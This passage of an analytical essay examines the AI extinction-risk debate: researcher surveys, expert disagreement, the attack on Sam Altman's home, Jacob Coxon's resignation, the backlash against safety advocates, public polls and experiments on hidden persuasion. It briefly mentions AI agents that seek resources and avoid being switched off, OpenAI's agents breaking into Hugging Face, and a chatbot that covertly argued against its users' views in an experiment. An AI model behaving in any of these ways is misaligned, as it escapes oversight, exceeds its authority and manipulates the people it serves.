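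Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping their invitation vague and offering everyone $50, and they found no sign of a large bias. Under the extreme assumption that everyone who ignored the survey would have answered below 10%, the share of researchers at or above that level would fall from about half to between 6% and 8%. That would still leave more than 1,000 published AI researchers who hold the view that critics call fringe.

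### Why another survey found only 3%

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at University College London, seems to show the opposite. Of the 4,260 researchers whose answers the team analysed, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The most common answer was deliberate misuse by criminals and others, at 11%, followed by accidental or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

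The two surveys can both be right because their questions were different. The London team asked people to write down the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next century could still worry more about fraud this year. No topic received more than 11%, so almost any concern would have looked like a minority interest. Another 4% named controlling AI or aligning it with human values, which is closely related to existential risk but had its own category.

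O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and for coming from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. Both points are reasonable. A question only about the probability of extinction gives people no chance to say that they think about AI in other terms. But their own survey had a lower response rate, 7.6%, and they collected the answers in the summer of 2024, nearly two years before publication. Karanam, a member of the team, overstated the result in the title of a summary for general readers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey asked what concerned researchers most, not whether existential risk concerned them.

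Other surveys are closer to Grace and colleagues' result. In their 2024 repeat, which Alexander cites, more than half of respondents again gave an estimate of 10% or above, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

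AI safety advocates may read this as evidence that sceptics have not studied the argument. But the scepticism could also come first, since people who find an idea implausible rarely learn its vocabulary, while people who already fear AI do. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. A better test would be to give a random group of sceptics the best arguments and measure whether their estimates change.

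The most recent survey suggests growing unease among AI researchers. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% preferred slower progress. The surveys used different questions, so the gap does not measure exactly how far opinion moved, but events since 2023 gave researchers a reason to reconsider. Respondents that year expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced results. One mathematician responded that the company had "annihilated" their field, according to a headline cited by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman. Researchers who misjudged the speed of progress may also have overestimated or underestimated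 the danger.

### Experts who reject the claim

Named experts disagree even more than the surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Hinton's is 10–20% and Amodei's is 10–25%. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent loss of power, and their estimates also assume different conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes a figure of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who was assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

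The sceptics offer arguments as well as low estimates of the risk. LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI with limits on what it pursues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly enough through businesses and institutions for ordinary safety measures to work. Klainerman, who questions the predictions of doom, points out that impressive results do not by themselves prove that AI has begun a self-sustaining acceleration in general intelligence. He is right, but such an acceleration may still come.

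These people are serious experts. A survey can show whether nearly everyone in their field agrees with them, but not that they are wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts in academia and industry say there is "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. The article cites no survey. Read strictly, the sentence may be true, because a researcher who puts the long-term risk at 5% could easily agree that nothing supports claims of "imminent" danger. But many readers would take it to mean that most experts dismiss the danger, and the surveys contradict that.

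Experts disagree widely. The typical researcher thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and few name it as their main worry. Those who expect extinction with near certainty, such as Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, hold a minority view.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested a man near OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to start a fire. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that opposed AI and discussed human extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on how superintelligent AI could eradicate humanity.

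An account in someone's name could belong to someone else, and interest in a bestselling book does not establish a motive. The document is stronger evidence. If prosecutors described it accurately and the suspect wrote it, fear of extinction was probably at least part of his reason for going to the house.

Industry figures, including Chris Lehane of OpenAI, soon blamed "doomers". In a blog post that day, Altman mentioned a different influence, an "incendiary" magazine article about him. Lehane had an interest in blaming his company's critics, and investigators later connected "John Doomer" to the political network he had reportedly helped set up. As with the warnings, his interest doesn't make the accusation false, but it does mean the accusation needs support beyond his word.

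The accusation also predated the attack. The invented reporter "Michael Chen" had already asked PauseAI about anti-AI "radicalism" in February. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

Earlier, in November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an apparent threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said that the person was no longer a member and that it was committed to nonviolence. Such statements are some evidence of what a group encourages, but not of how its warnings affect everyone who hears them.

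Critics can argue that the warnings encourage violence even if nobody has called for an attack. If a reader believes that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone on Earth, violence against them can look like self-defence. Writers who say that extinction is nearly certain can foresee that somebody will reason this way. John Sherman's remark about burning down data centres shows that advocates have noticed this possibility.

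Defenders of the warnings can answer that any sufficiently serious danger, including climate change and nuclear war, invites the same reasoning, and that nobody would want scientists to keep quiet about a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to agree on an international ban. They accept that states might have to use force to uphold it, which alarms critics, but a treaty backed by governments is very different from a petrol bomb thrown by one man. Attacking Altman would also do little to prevent the outcome they fear, because OpenAI and its competitors would carry on without him.

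### What would show that warnings caused it?

"Caused" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect knew of the warnings | Dated posts, purchases or messages that are clearly his | Supported by the Substack account and the alleged document |
| The warnings gave him his reason | His own explanation, recorded before or soon after the attack | Supported if the document is his |
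| He would not have attacked anyone without them | A history showing no earlier plans, threats or other grievances | Not established |
| Warnings increase violence in general | More attacks or threats where or when warnings spread, after allowing for other causes | Not established |
| AI safety advocates incited him | A message urging violence that he received and acted on | No such message has come to light |

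Lehane's accusation depends most on the third claim. People who attack public figures sometimes fix on a cause when they are already violent or desperate. Evidence from doctors, relatives and old messages could show whether that happened here. If the suspect had been peaceful until he read about extinction and then quickly began to plan an attack, the warnings would look much more important as a cause.

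A single case cannot establish the fourth claim. Researchers would need to compare threats against AI executives over several years with threats against the heads of other unpopular companies. The killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 shows that business leaders can become targets for reasons unrelated to human extinction. If threats against AI executives rose after each prominent warning while threats against other executives stayed level, that would be good evidence of an effect. However, it would be difficult to separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of anger about jobs or data centres, because all three attracted more attention in 2026.

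Incitement is a narrower charge than causing harm. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, American law has allowed punishment for advocating violence only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that asks for a treaty falls far short of that test. People can reasonably hold writers to a higher standard than criminal law does and ask them to say plainly that they oppose violence, especially when those writers tell readers that everyone may die.

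## How have money and hidden campaigns changed the debate about catastrophic risk?

Money and hidden campaigns have given each side good reason to ask who is behind the other's arguments. There is much less evidence that they changed what the public thinks about catastrophic risk. Americans became more supportive of AI regulation between 2025 and late 2026, but attention to the subject rose fastest around when a researcher resigned, not after any known increase in spending. Experiments suggest that hidden campaigns can persuade people, and that exposing these campaigns can also damage trust in honest advocates.

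### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

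The posts drew more than 100 million views within a day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw the warning was much smaller, but the audience was still unusually large for an employee's resignation.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower progress, although Anthropic would keep building.

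### Was it a "psyop"?

Critics soon called the warnings a "psyop" (psychological operation), a covert attempt to manipulate the public, but they disagreed about who was behind it. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column on the conservative site PJ Media, Pinsker (2026) suspected the AI companies. Pinsker pointed out that Amodei had asked for government rules and legal protections as well as a slowdown in his essay, and suggested that the companies wanted to become a protected cartel.

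Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, blamed effective altruists instead. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined either company, and that its experienced publicists had helped him choose his moment. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that Coxon had left two months before his shares vested. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's history, Pinsker's theory is less likely, because Coxon would have feared AI before Anthropic hired him and would not have needed the company to give him the idea.

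The technology publication Pirate Wires made the most specific allegation. Its article *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. The firm represents many prominent AI safety advocates. One source said it had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's resignation.

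If the sources are right, someone at the firm probably knew what was coming, and Coxon's denial was misleading unless he made it before the firm began helping him. But arranging interviews for Coxon would not mean the firm wrote his message, and he spoke under his own name about companies where he had worked. The allegation doesn't show that anyone paid him or told him what to say, so it does not amount to astroturfing. Dated emails between Coxon and DEY. would show whether he had hidden a client relationship.

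In response to the conspiracy theories, Obsolete argued that no astroturf campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument that nobody bought the attention, but it doesn't rule out a planned launch, since organisers can prepare an announcement without controlling how far it spreads. A planned launch would not make the warning false, and the replies from Hubinger and Amodei are better evidence about conditions at Anthropic than who booked the interviews.

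### Who spread the attacks on AI safety advocates?

Tyler Johnston instead studied the people attacking the advocates. Johnston used keyword searches to find more than 10,000 X posts, sorted the critics' posts into nine lines of attack, and counted how often each line appeared each day and how often each account used it. Model Republic published the study on 25 September.

Critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult" and tied AI safety to the "woke left". They also criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. None of these arguments was new, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

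Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or boosted much of the criticism. These accounts include Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, Innovation Council Action (a nonprofit that David Sacks supports) and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to Innovation Council Action and the White House. Innovation Council Action's involvement is awkward for the critics because a common complaint in the backlash was that rich donors were secretly behind the warnings, and the group has not named its own donors.

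The government joined in. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX".

But Johnston also found frequent critics with no known industry ties, including the commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who regards safety fears as industry hype. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole backlash to the industry.

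The method is open to stronger objections. Johnston selected accounts because they had posted the criticism, so the study can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. A similar search for people who praised Coxon would presumably turn up many employees of AI safety groups, but that would not prove the groups had organised the praise. The sudden increase in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation that makes the news for weeks gives opponents something to respond to even if nobody tells them to.

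Johnston's study gives good reason to think that industry figures were prominent in the backlash, but it contains no instructions or payments showing that they directed it, and Johnston did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Most of the organisations Johnston names were also arguing in public under their own names, which is open advocacy, however hard they pushed it. Model Republic's later study of Urban Legend is better evidence of the hidden part of the industry's effort.

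### Did opinion move as the spending rose?

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the most useful comparison, because the pollster asked about the same subjects in December 2025 and October 2026. Support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could produce a difference of around four points, so the increase is probably real but not large.

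Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after the resignation, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Several surveys from 2025 provide rough baselines for public opinion. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 31% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. YouGov found that 43% worried about AI ending the human race, down slightly from 46% in April 2023.

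| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Can the figures be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more AI regulation | 60% (December) | 66% (October) | Yes, both from Navigator Research |
| Puts AI among the five top priorities for the president and Congress | 7% (December) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) | Yes, all from Navigator |
| Accepts slower development for the sake of safety rules | 80% | 86% | Roughly; the questions differ |
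| Trusts companies on AI | 31% | 24% | Poorly; one question was about businesses that use AI, the other about leaders of AI companies |
| Worries about human survival | 43% | 73% | Poorly; "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than ending the human race |

The priority given to AI changed most. It rose by four points in the eight months to August, and then by ten points in two months, ten times as fast. Coxon's resignation and the coverage that followed fit the timing of this faster rise much better than advertising does. No known burst of advertising about AI matches it, most of the super PACs' adverts did not mention AI, and both networks had been spending for months by August.

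Concern about AI in daily life did not jump in the same way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, about the same as in March. The resignation may therefore have made AI feel more urgent to people who already disliked it, without changing many opinions of the technology.

Other polls that autumn also found widespread worry. In a Politico survey reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% too slowly.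 About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These figures show less fear of extinction than the headlines suggest. Pollsters asked the questions while the resignation was still in the news, and people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In Navigator's poll, 44% put safety and security among their top two concerns, but that answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity.

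Polls show no sign that Leading the Future has made Americans more relaxed about regulation, if that was what its donors hoped. The nonprofit in its network ran pro-AI adverts, but nobody can say how much worse opinion would have been without them. Support for the super PAC had also fallen by October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had taken in no new donations during the previous quarter.

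### Data centres, jobs and AI incidents

Several other things happened while political spending was growing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before Coxon resigned, and in Obsolete's view, news of the attack made people more receptive to his warning. If so, the resignation's effect depended partly on an event that no campaigner had arranged. Quinnipiac also mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its poll results.

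Jobs probably matter to more people. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Nationally, Navigator found that 49% of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt confident. People who feel insecure may be more anxious about everything, so the gap doesn't prove that fear for their jobs caused their view of AI.

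Anger about data centres may also have caused some of the change in opinion. Comparing towns near a proposed data centre with similar towns elsewhere would show how much of the change came from construction. National polls taken a few months apart cannot separate this cause from the others.

### Do hidden messages persuade people?

Researchers have tested how astroturfing affects opinions on subjects other than AI. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle ran an experiment with about 2,350 people in Germany for *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (2021). They added fake reader comments supporting the Russian government's position to Facebook news posts. Even a few comments shifted some readers' opinions or made them less certain. Warning people and rebutting the specific arguments beforehand protected them at first, but not two weeks later.

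In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), Michael Pfau and colleagues tested messages from corporate front groups, organisations whose names hide the businesses behind them. The messages worked in the short term, but when the researchers revealed who was behind them, the benefit disappeared and people's opinion of the companies fell sharply.

A field experiment from the 2024 American election more closely resembles Build American AI's use of lifestyle influencers. In *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025), Kirill Chmel and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive creators for about five months. Participants given a financial incentive to follow them adopted more liberal policy positions. Creators who rarely discussed politics had a larger effect per political video than those who discussed it constantly, apparently because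 viewers trusted them more. That supports the agency's decision to approach people who post about family life. But the creators in the experiment chose their own words over several months, while Build American AI's influencers worked from suggested scripts.

The newest experiment suggests that covert persuasion can be very weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 chatbot users. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

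The experiment tested chatbots rather than influencers, and its two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation focused on one policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and then avoid being obvious. Many hidden campaigns would face the same limitation. An influencer who slips a sentence about China into a cooking video has much less room to argue than someone who makes a whole video about AI policy.

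No experiment has measured the effects of the campaigns about AI. Studies of other subjects make it likely that the hidden messages influenced some of the people who saw them, but they give no reason to expect that a few dozen influencers and a news site with almost no readers changed national opinion.

### What happens after someone exposes a hidden campaign?

Exposing a hidden campaign can reduce trust in advocates who had no part in it. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Edward Walker and Andrew Le told participants about an advocacy group and, in some versions, revealed that outside interests had secretly organised it. This lowered trust in both the group and advocacy organisations generally. The experiment did not mention AI, but it supports the worry that "John Doomer" or an undisclosed payment to a creator could make the public suspicious of sincere advocates.

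Suppose a legislator's office receives 100 messages about an AI bill and later learns that 5 came from invented people. If the staff can't tell which ones, they should still count about 95 of the messages as real. But they may decide that the whole subject is full of fakes and ignore it. Five fake messages would then have led the office to disregard 95 real ones, even if the fakes persuaded nobody.

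A false accusation might have the same effect. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, describes five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults that tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true reports about themselves as misinformation. They did when the report was text, but generally not when it was a video. Calling Coxon's resignation a "psyop" similarly invites people to dismiss his message without answering it. His warning began as written posts, although he then appeared in interviews where viewers could judge him for themselves.

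### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested Kayser-Bril's theory that warnings about the future distract people from problems such as discrimination or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about present problems or AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants more throughout.

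This is good evidence against the simplest form of the theory. People do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry, so one fear need not replace another. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt after reading headlines, so their result leaves open whether catastrophic risk takes money, legislators' time or front-page space away from other problems.

### Which effects on the debate have anyone's data behind them?

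Observers describe several wider effects on the debate. Some have been measured, some are plausible but unmeasured, and others rest on assertion.

Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field. In Hickok's view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The claim that civil-rights concerns are losing out is informed, but no count of bills, hearings or grants accompanies it. Officials are still addressing some present harms. Hashim and Irwin reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

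**It is plausible that arguments about funding displace arguments about evidence.** After Coxon resigned, Pirate Wires investigated who had booked his interviews, and Johnston investigated who was attacking his allies. Neither inquiry could show whether Anthropic had a workable safety plan. But Johnston also describes weeks of serious coverage of AI risks, and some critics argued about substance. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), for example, contends that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and give fewer people control of it. Readers can assess that argument without knowing who pays anyone. Nobody has counted how much of the coverage dealt with motives and how much with evidence, before or after the money arrived.

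It is plausible that attacks publicise the issue. Bores made this argument about the adverts against him. It fits the Coxon episode less well, because his posts had already spread widely before most of the backlash. AI kept rising as a public priority between September and October, so the attacks evidently did not push the subject out of public attention, but it is unknown whether they helped it spread.

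**"Safety" could plausibly become a partisan marker among politicians, but polls are evidence against this happening among voters.** Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry and describes them as a partisan class posing as neutral. It mentions that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests AI models well. An article like this encourages conservatives to judge safety research by the researchers' politics.

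Political spending cannot have started this, however, because the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, before either super PAC network existed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations". Each network also supports both Democrats and Republicans.

Republicans are also divided. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes Trump supporters who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the budget bill if she had known the moratorium was in it. Texas state senator Angela Paxton wanted light regulation but still thought guardrails were important.

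The Trump administration became more worried as AI grew more capable. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says the administration went from dismissing safety concerns to "something that resembles a mild panic" in less than a year, as the National Security Agency used a new model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. In October 2026, weeks after Trump's "HOAX" post, the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models.

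Voters are less divided over AI regulation than politicians are. In Navigator's October poll, a month into the backlash, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation, although Johnston thought the effort to associate AI regulation with extremism and partisan politics was in many ways working.
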